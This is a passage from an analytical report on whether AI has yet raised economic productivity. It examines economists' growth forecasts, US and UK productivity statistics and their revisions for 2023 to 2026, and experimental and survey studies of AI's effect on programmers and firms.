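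The survey may have encouraged this by displaying historical data prominently, and Karger and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have stayed too close to that data. Some participants also departed from the written scenario, most often by assuming faster progress in cognitive work and slower progress in robotics, so their forecasts are for a somewhat different scenario.

The economists' main argument was that AI being able to do a task doesn't mean it will be used for it. In their written explanations, they pointed to electricity, cars and personal computers, which took decades to affect productivity. Power plants, chip factories and data centers take years to build, and people remain a bottleneck in some sectors. Several economists were skeptical that any developed country could sustain double-digit growth, because none ever has. The skeptical side in *The Great Inflection*, an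 Asterisk debate about explosive growth, similarly argues that electricity, modern chemistry and computers all transformed daily life, yet US growth stayed close to 2% a year.

The historical record is a weaker guide here than it seems, because electricity and computers took over only some tasks. Workers moved to others that machines could not do, so the economy still depended on the number of workers. In the rapid scenario, AI could do most of those other tasks too. The argument about power plants and factories does not depend on the comparison with past technologies, and it is a good reason to expect a delay of several years, though a less convincing reason to expect a delay of two decades.

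Superforecasters and AI experts also gave low forecasts. Under rapid progress, the superforecasters' median forecast for growth in the late 2040s is 4.0% and the AI experts' is 5.3%, although a quarter of the AI experts forecast 10% or more. Superforecasters earned their reputation mostly on geopolitical questions that resolved much sooner, so their record only modestly supports a forecast about the 2040s.

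If the objection is right, GDP and productivity will be much better evidence about AI progress by the end of the decade than the economists' answers imply. The objection matters less for interpreting data up to 2026, unless growth also starts to rise several years before AI can do most work.

### Signs that could come before faster growth

In *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy*, an article in the online magazine AI Frontiers, Shenk (2026) traces the difference between low and high forecasts to three questions. For each question, he suggests data that could help show which forecasts are right without waiting for GDP.

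The first is which tasks AI can learn. Acemoglu distinguishes easy tasks, where success is simple to measure, from hard ones such as diagnosing a patient or teaching a class, and expects AI to contribute little to the hard ones. Korinek thinks that difficulty is a matter of degree and that better AI will keep moving up the scale. Shenk proposes looking at wages. If copywriters' pay falls while that of nurses, teachers and tradespeople holds up, Acemoglu's view is doing well. If pay gaps between occupations narrow as firms adopt AI, and faster than retraining could explain, Korinek's is. (Shenk describes their growth forecasts as 25-fold apart, but he divides Korinek's 18% a year by Acemoglu's gain over ten years. With both expressed per year, the ratio is about 250.)

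The second question is whether firms and institutions can absorb AI's capabilities. The OECD's economists emphasize regulation, licensing and legal liability, while Goldman Sachs's economists expect investors to fund whatever proves profitable. To judge this, Shenk would watch whether adoption speeds up in regulated sectors such as health care, since technology and finance companies were always likely to adopt AI early.

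The third is whether AI can automate research itself. If it can, faster discovery could keep raising the growth rate, rather than AI bringing only a one-time gain in the level of output. Shenk suggests tracking patents per dollar of research spending, the success rates of clinical trials and, above all, whether scientific output begins to rise with spending on computing instead of with the number of researchers.

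In May 2026 he judged that the skeptics were "winning on points". Adoption was slower than headlines suggested, pay gaps were not narrowing and scientific productivity showed no upturn. But he also wrote that people who predict explosive growth "are not making a claim about 2026", so the lack of early signs is not evidence against their forecasts. That goes too far if early signs are even slightly more likely when high forecasts are right than when low ones are, because their absence then counts a little against the high forecasts.

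Steady pay for nurses in 2026 would be only weak evidence for Acemoglu's view over Korinek's. Both would expect AI to affect copywriters before nurses. Acemoglu predicts that nurses' pay will hold steady in the long run, but Korinek's view also implies steady pay until AI can do nurses' tasks.

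## Measured US productivity growth, 2023 to 2026, and AI's share in it

US labor productivity grew by about 2.4% a year from 2022 to 2025, well above its 1.5% average from 2007 to 2019. The increase is larger than most of the AI effects forecasters with either short or long timelines expected by then. But productivity can rise for many reasons besides AI, and the official figures change after publication.

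The table gives the yearly figures for the nonfarm business sector that BLS published in March 2026. BLS has since revised recent data, so the growth figures for the last two years may have changed by a few tenths of a percentage point.

| Year | Output | Hours worked | Labor productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 7.6% | 5.4% | 2.1% |
| 2022 | 2.5% | 4.0% | −1.5% |
| 2023 | 3.1% | 1.1% | 2.0% |
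| 2024 | 2.9% | 0.0% | 3.0% |
| 2025 | 2.6% | 0.4% | 2.2% |

Output growth slowed a little each year from 2023 to 2025. Productivity grew faster in 2024 than in 2023 only because hours worked stopped growing. Hours could have stopped growing because AI did some of the work, but slow hiring for any other reason would produce the same figures.

The timing also makes it harder to credit AI for the growth. Productivity grew fastest in 2024, when generative AI assisted with only about 3% of working hours. By the third quarter of 2026, year-on-year growth had fallen to 2.1%, even though AI companies' revenue had multiplied. If AI added 0.1 percentage points to growth in 2024 and 0.5 points in the latest year, growth from all other sources would have fallen from 2.9% to 1.6%. That is possible, but it would mean that most of the year-to-year change came from something other than AI.

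### Where the comparison starts

BLS compares productivity growth across whole business cycles. Growth has averaged 2.2% a year since the end of 2019, up from 1.5% in the previous cycle. The average since 1947 is also about 2.2%, so recent growth is a return to the long-run average after a weak period.

Even the return to average depends on the starting date, because productivity moved strangely during the pandemic.

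| Period | Average growth per year |
|---|---|
| End of 2007 to end of 2019 | 1.5% |
| End of 2019 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.2% |
| 2020 to 2025 | 1.5% |
| 2021 to 2025 | 1.4% |
| 2022 to 2025 | 2.4% |

The last three rows compare yearly averages. January 2026 data from The Productivity Institute, a British research body, similarly show growth of 1.3% a year since the first quarter of 2021. Growth measured from 2020 or 2021 is therefore no faster than in the previous cycle.

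Much of the difference comes from 2020. Lockdowns closed restaurants, hotels and shops, where output per hour is low, so the average for the remaining work jumped. The size of the jump is uncertain. According to Batten (2022), BLS later raised its estimate of annualized growth in the second quarter of 2020 from 10.3% to 17.9%. Growth measured from 2020 starts at an artificially high level, while growth measured from 2022 starts just after productivity had fallen by 1.5%. The end of 2019 is a safer starting point because it was the peak of an expansion.

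With the end of 2019 still as the starting point, the BLS averages imply growth of about 1.8% a year to 2022 and 2.4% a year from 2022 to 2025. Most of the improvement on 1.5% would then have come after ChatGPT. But if the dividing line is 2021, growth was about 3.7% a year before it and 1.4% after it, and all of the improvement came before ChatGPT. Carollo and colleagues' judgment that most of the change preceded current AI is therefore reasonable but far from certain, because moving the dividing line by one year can reverse it.

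### How revisions changed the figures

BLS first estimated that productivity grew at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter of 2025, then raised the figure to 5.2% in March 2026. Its estimate of output growth stayed at 5.4%, but its estimate of growth in hours fell from 0.5% to 0.2% after its annual correction to the payroll data. In the September release, the estimate for that quarter was still 5.2% in the business sector, which is the nonfarm sector plus farms.

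The correction had a larger effect on year-on-year growth for the same quarter, raising it from 1.9% to 2.4%, according to Haver Analytics' *U.S. Productivity Increases More than Expected in Q4* (2026). BLS had revised hours down in every quarter from the second quarter of 2024 to the third quarter of 2025, and the revisions accumulated.

Later quarters moved in both directions. The figures below are annual rates for the nonfarm business sector.

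| Quarter | First estimate | Later estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2025 | 4.9% | 5.2% in March 2026 |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 2.8% | 1.8% in late March 2026, 1.6% by June |
| First quarter of 2026 | 0.8% | 0.3% in June, 0.8% by September |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 1.4% | 2.1% in November |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 3.6% | – |

BLS lowered its estimate of productivity growth in the fourth quarter of 2025 by one percentage point within three weeks. Haver Analytics' *Productivity Growth* (2026) attributes the cut to weaker output growth, which BLS revised from 2.6% to 1.5%. BLS also cut its estimate for the first quarter of 2026, to 0.3%, and later restored the original figure. Haver Analytics' *U.S. Q1 Productivity and Unit Labor Cost Growth Revised Down* (2026) attributes that cut to weaker output as well.

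Also in March 2026, Imas wrote that aggregate data were beginning to show AI's gains. The revision to hours was good evidence that productivity had grown faster than people thought, but it didn't show why. Together with the first estimate for the fourth quarter, it raised average growth since 2019 from 2.0% to 2.2% a year. That 0.2-point increase is larger than the 0.16 points a year that a middle reading of *AI 2027* implied for AI.

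The 3.6% for the third quarter of 2026 is a first estimate too. Lucia Mutikani, in *US worker productivity surges in third quarter*, reported that economists had expected 2.8%. If BLS revises the 3.6% as much as it revised earlier first estimates, there is roughly an 80% chance that its third estimate will be between 2.6% and 5.0%.

Productivity growth in 2026 looks less impressive year on year. *Q1 2026* (Fleming, 2026) described a revival, with year-on-year growth rising from 2.5% at the end of 2025 to 2.9% in the first quarter of 2026. Growth then fell to 2.2% in the second quarter and 2.1% in the third. The third-quarter decline came despite strong quarterly growth, because the even stronger growth in the third quarter of 2025 no longer counted toward the yearly change.

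### How large an AI effect would have to be to stand out

The usual measure of noise is the standard deviation, which is roughly the typical distance of a figure from its average. If yearly growth has standard deviation σ and one year's deviation tells us nothing about the next, an average over n years has standard deviation

σ / √n

A four-year average is therefore half as noisy as a single year. The table applies this to the BLS figures for 2021 to 2025, with and without the fall in 2022. Its last column shows the smallest effect that would clearly stand out, which we take to be two standard deviations.

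| Years used | One year | Four-year average | Effect that would stand out over four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 to 2025 | 1.8 points | 0.9 points | 1.8 points a year |
| The same years without 2022 | 0.5 points | 0.2 points | About 0.5 points a year |

Five years are too few for a reliable estimate. The pandemic makes the first row higher than in normal times, but leaving out the worst year makes the second row too low, so the true level of noise is probably in between. Single quarters are much noisier. In the business sector, annualized growth ranged from −1.0% to 5.2% between the first quarter of 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, with a standard deviation of about 2 points.

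AI companies' revenue suggested that AI was adding 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points to annual productivity growth. Only the top of that range would stand out in a four-year average, and only if the table's second row is right. Even then, economists would have to know how fast productivity would have grown without AI, which they can only estimate.

The same problem affects the claim that growth has risen at all. With a yearly standard deviation of 1.8 points, an average over the nearly seven years since 2019 has a standard deviation of about 0.7 points, which is as large as the improvement on the previous cycle. With the smaller standard deviation, the rise would be clear. Productivity has probably returned to a faster trend, but the rise could also be a run of good luck after a difficult decade.

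### Ways to estimate AI's contribution

Since the national accounts don't record AI's contribution, researchers have to build it up from other data. One common method uses surveys in which workers report how often they use AI and how much time it saves them:

gain in output per hour ≈ share of hours worked with AI × extra output in each of those hours

If people used AI in 3% of working hours in 2024 and produced 25% more in those hours, output per hour would have been about 0.75% higher. Spread over 2023 and 2024, that is a little under 0.4 points a year. AI keeps adding to growth only if people use it more or get more out of it. If its share of hours rose to 8% by 2026 with the same benefit, it would have added another 1.25% over 2025 and 2026, or about 0.6 points a year. The 25% and the 8% are invented, but they illustrate how AI can appear to explain a large part of recent growth even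 if few people use it much.

The weak step in the estimate is the assumption that saved time becomes extra output. An office worker who finishes a report an hour early may start another task, wait for a colleague's reply or take a longer break. If only half of the saved time goes into more work, the actual gain is half the estimate. Workers may also misjudge how much time they save.

AI companies can estimate time savings from records of what people ask their models to do. For each task, researchers estimate how long a person would have needed without AI, compare that with the time taken with it, and weight the savings by what workers in each occupation earn. The records are detailed and don't depend on workers' memories. But nobody observes how long the same person would have taken alone, or how long they later spend checking and correcting the answer. People also tend to use AI for tasks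 it does well, so the savings on those tasks are a poor guide to the savings on an occupation's other work. If researchers then assume that everyone in the occupation uses AI, they are estimating a possible future gain, which can't be subtracted from past productivity growth.

Comparing industries avoids these problems because it uses measured output. If AI raises productivity, growth should have picked up most in the industries that use AI most. Highfill and Samuels's preliminary results at BEA suggest that it did, though they depend on the choice of model. The comparison's weakness is that it assumes the industries would have followed similar paths without AI. Software and finance firms adopted AI early, but they also had good data, skilled staff and money to invest, any of which could have raised their productivity without AI.

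The BLS releases allow two crude comparisons of this kind, and neither suggests that AI raised productivity growth. Language models mostly help with office work, so manufacturing should benefit less than the rest of the economy. Yet manufacturing productivity fell 0.4% in 2023 and rose 2.0% in 2025, its best year since 2010. Over the same period, productivity growth in the whole nonfarm business sector increased by only 0.2 percentage points. Manufacturing may have been recovering from a bad spell, since its productivity was still 3.0% below its 2011 peak in early 2026, according to Fleming.

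Finance gives a similar result. Productivity at nonfinancial corporations grew by 3.1% in the year to the second quarter of 2026, compared with 2.2% for the nonfarm business sector. If early adopters of AI in finance were driving national growth, growth should be lower without them. But the gap is weak evidence against an AI effect, because the corporate series also leaves out unincorporated businesses, such as many law firms, and BLS measures its output differently, from costs and incomes.

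### Hiring, investment and prices

BLS lists several influences on labor productivity besides technology, including investment, how fully firms use their capacity, how they organize production, and their workers' skill and effort. A few of these could explain a good part of recent growth without AI.

Slow growth in hours is the most obvious possible explanation for the rise in productivity growth. In early 2026, ColoradoBiz reported that economists thought AI investment was raising output while hiring slowed. When hours grow more slowly, capital per hour grows faster. If capital's share of income is 40%, each one-point drop in hours growth adds 0.4 points to labor productivity growth. Hours growth fell by 1.1 points between 2023 and 2024. That drop alone would add about 0.44 points, or a little under half of that year's rise in productivity growth, even with no improvement in technology.

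Slow hiring also means that fewer employees are new to their jobs, which can raise average productivity. ANI (2026), an Indian news agency, reported that US employers hired 5.4 million people in September 2026. At that pace, about a tenth of employees are in their first three months. If these employees produce 20% less than others, a one-tenth fall in hiring would make the average worker about 0.2% more productive. This one-time gain is too small to explain several years of faster growth.

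The effect of weak hiring may reverse over time. Marketplace's *What continued productivity growth might say about this economy* (2026) suggested in November that a lack of hiring may be holding down productivity. This could happen if people stay in jobs that suit them badly because few employers are recruiting, and if young people miss out on experience.

AI could be one reason firms hire fewer people, in which case slow hiring would be part of AI's effect. The September figures show little sign of mass replacement, since job openings and resignations rose and layoffs barely changed. But a firm can use AI to avoid hiring without laying anyone off, so the layoff figures can't show whether AI is slowing hiring.

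Investment may account for more. The San Francisco Fed figure that Frey cited put TFP growth at 0.2% over a year, after adjusting for how intensively capital and labor were used. Labor productivity grew by about 2.5% from the fourth quarter of 2024 to the fourth quarter of 2025. If the 0.2% refers to roughly the same period, more than 2 percentage points of that growth came from extra capital, a more skilled workforce and more intensive use of both. Building data centers would add to the extra capital. That would leave little growth to attribute to AI making other work more efficient. A single year's TFP figure is very uncertain, though, because it includes any error in measuring output, hours or capital.

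The labor share, the part of output that goes to workers as pay, was 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since BLS records began in 1947. It would fall if AI were replacing workers, because income would shift to the owners of capital. But it also falls when firms raise prices faster than pay, whether or not they use AI. In that quarter, business-sector prices rose at an annual rate of 7.4% and hourly pay at 2.4%. Mutikani attributes rising price pressures to the US-Israeli war with Iran.

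Fast inflation also makes productivity harder to measure. Statisticians calculate real output by dividing the value of sales by a price index. If the index understates inflation by half a percentage point, output and productivity both appear to grow half a point too fast. An error that large would equal the highest estimate of AI's contribution based on company revenue.

### The United Kingdom

British firms can buy the same AI tools as American ones, so a common AI effect should appear in both countries at about the same time. *Q3 2026* (McKeogh and Ortega-Argiles, 2026) reports that UK output per hour was 2.5% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. The American figure was 2.1%. But since 2019, output per hour has risen only 8.8% in the UK, compared with about 16% in the United States.

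The timing differs even more than the totals. McKeogh and Ortega-Argiles's figures imply that British output per hour was about 2% above its 2019 level in the third quarter of 2024, so about three quarters of the rise since 2019 came in the following two years.

| | 2019 to third quarter of 2024 | Third quarter of 2024 to third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | About 0.4% a year | About 3.3% a year |
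| United States | About 2.2% a year | About 2.2% a year |

British productivity growth accelerated sharply as AI tools improved, after years of stagnation, but the cause was more probably something particular to the UK than AI. US figures show no acceleration over the same two years. AI could explain both patterns only if British firms had used it far better than American ones, or if something else had slowed US productivity growth by about as much as AI raised it.

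The Office for National Statistics (ONS), the British statistical agency, first used a new method for estimating hours worked in its November 2026 release. The old method relied on a household survey that recorded more hours than payroll data and the new method do, so productivity appeared to grow more slowly. In both countries, productivity growth has recently looked better partly because statisticians concluded that people had worked fewer hours. The British figures cover the whole economy, including government, while the American ones cover only nonfarm businesses, so small differences between the two countries mean little.

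### What the data allow AI to have contributed

Total productivity growth puts limits on AI's effect, although none of these figures measures that effect. Whatever AI contributed, other sources must account for the rest. The table uses average growth of 2.4% a year from 2022 to 2025, the period most favorable to AI.

| AI's contribution per year | Growth from everything else |
|---|---|
| 0.07 points (Acemoglu's inputs, spread over ten years) | 2.3% |
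| 0.16 points (middle case for *AI 2027*) | 2.2% |
| 0.5 points (highest estimate from AI companies' revenue) | 1.9% |
| 0.9 points | 1.5%, as in 2007 to 2019 |
| 1.3 points (highest OECD estimate) | 1.1% |
| 3 points | −0.6% |

If AI added 0.9 points a year to productivity growth, it would account for the whole improvement on the 2007 to 2019 cycle. AI could have added more only if growth from other sources fell below its already weak average for that cycle. The OECD's figure of 1.3 points would require a moderate fall, which the reorganization of firms around AI could partly explain. If AI had added 3 points a year, output per hour would have shrunk without it, but there was no recession or other obvious disaster in those years to cause that.

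The data therefore support the weaker of the two meanings of "null". Productivity growth has probably risen, but nobody can yet show how much of the rise is due to AI. The stronger claim, that growth has not risen, is true only of comparisons that start around 2020 or 2021, when the pandemic had distorted the level of productivity. The figures are consistent with an AI effect of zero, and also with one of half a percentage point a year, which would add more than $100 billion to output each year.

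## Experiments and company studies of AI's effect on productivity

National statistics can't show what the same workers would have produced without AI. Experimenters can estimate this by letting people use AI for some tasks, forbidding it for others and comparing the results. Company records and surveys cover more people over longer periods, but the people and firms they cover choose whether to use AI, and those that use it may differ in other ways from those that don't.

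*AI 2027* and similar forecasts rely on AI speeding up programmers, and then AI researchers, before it transforms the rest of the economy, so studies of software developers test part of that mechanism. Surveys of ordinary firms mostly measure how much those firms have adopted AI, and adoption could still be low shortly before transformative AI arrives.

### METR's 2025 trial

The METR trial in which AI slowed programmers down is still the best-known experiment of this kind. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) describes the trial, which recruited 16 developers who worked on large open-source projects. They had contributed to their projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code.

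Each developer listed real tasks, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI on that task. Because developers defined the tasks before the coin flip, they could not make AI look better by splitting one job into several. They completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. The tasks took two hours on average. When developers used AI, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models.

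The main result is the proportional change in working time:

change in time = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time with AI forbidden) − 1

| | Change in time with AI allowed |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% |
| Machine learning experts' forecast | −38% |
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | −24% |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% |
| Measured result | +19% |

Tasks took 19% longer with AI allowed, equivalent to finishing about 16% fewer tasks per hour. The confidence interval runs from 2% to 39% longer, so the true slowdown could have been tiny or severe. The 19% figure adjusts for task difficulty because the tasks with AI allowed happened to be slightly harder. Without the adjustment, the slowdown is 34%.

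Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations, partly by studying recordings of the developers' screens. They found evidence for five: the developers were too optimistic about AI, they knew their projects very well, the projects were large and complex, the AI was unreliable, and it lacked unwritten knowledge about how each project worked. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code. But 246 tasks are too few to separate the explanations confidently.

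The trial provides little evidence about AI in late 2026. It tested models from the spring of 2025, and Becker and colleagues warned at the time that later ones might speed up the same developers. They also thought AI could already help substantially with small new projects or unfamiliar code. Much of the code AI researchers write is probably more like that than like a mature open-source project, so even in 2025 the trial was only modest evidence against AI speeding up AI research.

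The developers believed AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down, even though they were fairly good at predicting which tasks would take longest, with a correlation of about 0.6 between forecast and actual times. Workers' estimates of how much time AI saves them may therefore be wrong even about whether AI speeds them up or slows them down.

### METR's follow-up studies

In August 2025 METR (2026) began a second experiment with newer tools, including agents such as Claude Code. Ten developers from the first trial and 47 new ones submitted a total of more than 800 tasks.

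| Developers | Change in time with AI allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| From the first trial | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Newly recruited | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both estimates point to a speed-up, but both intervals include zero. METR also considers the data unreliable evidence of AI's effect, because too many developers no longer wanted to work without it. Some declined to take part. Of those who did, 30% to 50% said they had withheld some tasks because they might have had to do them without AI. One developer avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without.

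Suppose a developer has ten tasks of equal length. AI cuts the time for eight of them by 5% and for the other two by half, so the true saving is 14%. If the developer submits only the first eight, the measured saving will be 5%. People who benefit most from AI are also the most likely to refuse to take part, which lowers the estimate further.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made developers less willing to give up AI for the study. Working time was hard to record because developers can do something else while an AI agent runs. METR concludes that its estimates are probably too low and that developers were likely faster with AI in early 2026 than a year before, but it calls the data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change.

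Developers' refusal to work without AI for $50 an hour is some evidence that it makes them more productive. They clearly value it, but that may be because it makes the work less tiring, or because they overestimate the time it saves, as the participants in the first trial did.

In January 2026, METR analyzed transcripts of seven of its technical staff working with Claude Code and estimated that the tool sped up the tasks they used it for by a factor of 1.5 to 13 (METR 2026). METR treats these figures as a soft upper bound on the staff's real productivity gain. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an interactive chart that would otherwise have taken a week. If the researcher would never have spent a week on it, the time saved greatly exceeds the value gained.

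From February to April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much more value they were creating with AI, rather than how much faster they were working. METR's *Featured Research* reports a median answer of 1.4 to 2 times as much, but says there are reasons to doubt a gain that large.

Epoch AI instead examined programmers' output, estimating the engineering effort behind each day's work by 41 contributors to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The share of working days with at least 12 hours' worth of effort rose from 7% in the third quarter of 2025 to 25% in the second quarter of 2026. The share had been 15% in the project's first few months, so part of the increase reversed an earlier fall. Epoch AI considers the figures suggestive of a productivity gain from AI but not causal evidence, because it couldn't observe how long the same work would have taken without AI.

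These studies make it likely that AI was speeding up programming by early 2026, but the gain could have been 10% or 100%. They don't show whether AI research was then running at 1.5 times its normal speed, as *AI 2027* predicted.

### A company that set out to double its output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked engineers to double their productivity within twelve months by using AI. The company measured progress in merged pull requests per engineer per month. A pull request is a set of code changes that a developer submits for review, and merging it adds the changes to the company's code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

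The company reached its target in the tenth month, but that comparison with early 2025 includes the effects of everything else that changed at the company. To isolate the effect of AI, He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after the developer started using AI with the change over the same months for others at the company whose AI use stayed the same.

| Measure | Pull requests, relative to no AI or to early 2025 |
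|---|---|
| Merged, per engineer, before and after | 2.31x |
| Submitted, per active developer, before and after | 2.09x |
| Effect of AI at April 2026 levels of use, simpler model | 1.72x |
| The same effect, allowing for changes in each calendar month | 1.46x |
| Average effect after adoption, two stricter methods | 1.14x and 1.18x |

The 1.46x figure is He and colleagues' preferred estimate. The stricter methods compare AI users only with developers who have not yet started using it, and neither result is statistically significant. He and colleagues argue that these methods understate AI's effect because they attribute the rapid company-wide rise of early 2026 to the passage of time. That is plausible, but the company did not assign AI at random, so nobody can tell how much of the rise would have happened without it.

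The announcement itself had little effect. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and kept growing with use, to roughly 1.5 times its original level after three months and twice its original level after nine. Most of the gain therefore took months, even for programmers with unlimited access to the best tools. He and colleagues could not separate the effect of practice from that of the better models released during the same period.

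Setting a target tempts people to meet it without doing more work, for example by splitting one pull request into several. He and colleagues found that the typical pull request had grown from 35 lines of changes to 61, and that extra working days explained at most a fifth of the gain. But the added lines may reflect wordier code rather than more work. In METR's 2025 trial, developers wrote 47% more lines per hour of forecast work when they could use AI, even though they took longer to finish.

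Much of the burden shifted to code reviewers. The number of pull requests more than tripled, while the number of reviewers grew by only half. The share of pull requests reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share reviewed by an AI rose from about 19% to 84%. Developers did not later reverse a larger share of changes, which suggests that quality did not fall sharply, though problems such as hard-to-maintain code might not show up for years.

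The gain also depended on the age of the code. Using AI raised output by 44% in projects the company had started since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, an effect too small to distinguish from zero. This helps reconcile the study with METR's trial, in which developers worked on projects that were ten years old on average.

The company was unusually keen on AI, so He and colleagues regard their results as an upper bound for the industry. That makes the company useful to study for timelines, because AI laboratories are at least as eager to use their own tools. A 1.46x increase in pull requests would be meaningful if it carried over to research. But the figure is also compatible with long timelines, since programming is what current AI does best.

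### How a gain in coding shrinks before it reaches final output

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured how AI's gains in writing code change at later steps in producing software. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, and matched each one with a similar developer from the same week a year earlier. The table gives the combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

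| Stage | Output relative to no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3x |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8x |
| Pull requests | 2.5x |
| Projects worked on | 1.5x |
| Releases (versions ready for users) | 1.3x |

Demirer and colleagues found that coding activity, measured in commits, rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. They attribute the difference to a bottleneck like the one in *GATE*, because people still do some of the work at each stage, such as reviewing changes and deciding what to release.

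Their model combines the output of each stage with the human effort needed at the next. How much AI's gain shrinks depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one input can make up for a lack of the other. They estimate it at 0.25, which means that extra code is a poor substitute for human effort. If code and human effort start at 1 and matter equally (the equal weights are invented), the output of one stage is:

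output = [½ × code^(−3) + ½ × human effort^(−3)]^(−1/3)

The power of −3 comes from the elasticity, since (0.25 − 1) ÷ 0.25 = −3. If AI doubles the amount of code while human effort stays the same, output rises by 21%. Ten times as much code raises output by 26%, and even unlimited code would not raise it by more. That output is then an input to the next stage, where the gain shrinks again. After three human stages, ten times as much code yields only about 5% more finished software.

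The calculation also shows what happens if AI takes over the later stages one by one and does ten times as much at each stage as people did.

| Human stages left after coding | Finished software, relative to no AI |
|---|---|
| Three | 1.05x |
| Two | 1.10x |
| One | 1.26x |
| None | 10x |

Nearly all of the gain arrives when AI takes over the last human stage. Until then, AI can become much better at most of a job while output barely changes, which is a concrete reason to take the late-growth version of short timelines seriously. The model doesn't imply that AI will soon take over that stage, and someone with long timelines can use it while expecting people to remain necessary at some stage for decades.

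In AI research, the shortage of chips for experiments may be a similar bottleneck, so ten times as much code could yield only slightly faster progress. Short-timeline forecasts therefore depend more on whether faster coding speeds up research than on how much faster coding becomes.

The gain in national output is even smaller than the gain in finished software, because software developers receive only about 2% of total pay. If half of them use these tools and produce 30% more software, national output rises by roughly 0.2%, or 0.06 percentage points a year over three years.

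Even that assumes people use the additional software. Demirer and colleagues examined four large marketplaces, including Apple's App Store and Google Play. The number of new apps had risen in most of them since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen in any. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need longer to discover them. The marketplaces exclude software that companies write for their own use or sell to other businesses, so these results don't show that all of the extra code was worthless.

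The study is also observational. Developers may adopt a coding agent just when they start a busy project, which would make the agent seem to raise output more than it does. Demirer and colleagues reduced this problem by comparing adopters with developers who were equally active at the time, and found no difference in the two groups' trends before adoption.

*Data from: Who is using AI to code?* (2026) uses a different method and reports a much smaller effect. The researchers trained a program to recognize AI-written code and applied it to the work of 160,000 developers. They estimate that AI wrote about 29% of new Python functions (small units of code) in the United States, but that this raised developers' online code contributions by only 3.6%.

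### What executives report

Surveys of ordinary firms find much smaller effects than studies of programmers do. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia about how AI had affected their own firms. The four surveys took place between November 2025 and January 2026, and central banks helped to run three of them.

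| | All four countries | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Firms that use AI | 69% | 78% |
| Executives who saw no effect on productivity over the past three years | 89% | 91% |
| Average expected gain in productivity over the next three years | 1.4% | 2.25% |

The average gain over the past three years was 0.29%, or about 0.1 percentage points a year, which is close to the 0.07 points a year that Acemoglu's inputs imply. An earlier abstract by Yotzov and colleagues put the share seeing no effect at "over 80%", and that figure is also in circulation. Few of the executives use AI heavily, and their average use is about an hour and a half a week.

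The averages are approximate because executives chose between five categories instead of giving a number. Yotzov and colleagues counted a positive effect of less than 5% as 2.5% and any larger one as 7.5%. An executive whose firm had gained 0.5% might well have answered "no impact". If every firm in that category had gained 0.5%, the average past gain would be about 0.7%, more than double the published figure.

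The treatment of large expected gains matters more for timelines. An executive who expects AI to raise productivity by 50% is counted as expecting 7.5%. If 2% of firms expected a gain that large, the true average would be about 2.3% instead of 1.4%. Even so, 60% of executives expect no effect by around the end of 2028, so most of them do not expect AI to take over their firms' work soon.

The survey is good evidence that AI had not yet changed most firms, but the executives' expectations are weaker evidence about whether it will. Yotzov and colleagues show that executives forecast their own firms' sales and employment for the coming year well, but those forecasts mostly require knowledge of customers and orders. Forecasting AI's effect also requires a view about what AI will be able to do in 2028, and the head of a construction company has no special insight into that.

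By contrast, the Richmond Fed's *AI Survey Appendix* reports that the average firm in a survey of financial executives credited AI with a 1.8% rise in labor productivity in 2025 and expected a 3.0% rise in 2026. *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) also reports gains, which varied by sector, in a survey of nearly 750 executives.

A gain of 1.8% is unlikely to be typical of the whole economy. US productivity grew by 2.2% in 2025, so only 0.4 percentage points would be left for everything else. The firms in the survey may differ from others, and executives may credit AI with improvements that would have happened anyway. The larger of the two surveys' estimates is six times the smaller, even though it covers a shorter period, which shows how much such answers depend on whom researchers ask and how.

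### Danish pay and hours

Tax and employment records avoid errors in self-assessment, at least for pay and hours. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, linked such records in Denmark to a survey of 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces. They chose eleven occupations that AI chatbots should affect early, including software developers, accountants, journalists and teachers. They compared workers who adopted chatbots with similar workers who did not, before and after ChatGPT appeared.

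By December 2024, chatbots had made no measurable difference to adopters' earnings or recorded hours, and Humlum and Vestergaard rule out average effects larger than 2%. This holds even for people who used chatbots every day or said they saved a lot of time. Employment had fallen among young workers in exposed occupations, as in the United States, but firms that encouraged chatbot use did not account for the fall.

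Chatbots had nevertheless changed how people worked. Where employers encouraged chatbot use, supplied a company chatbot and offered training, 93% of workers had tried one and 19% of workers reported saving more than an hour a day. Most users said they spent the saved time on other tasks. Some of these tasks existed only because of AI, such as checking its output or, for teachers, detecting homework written with it.

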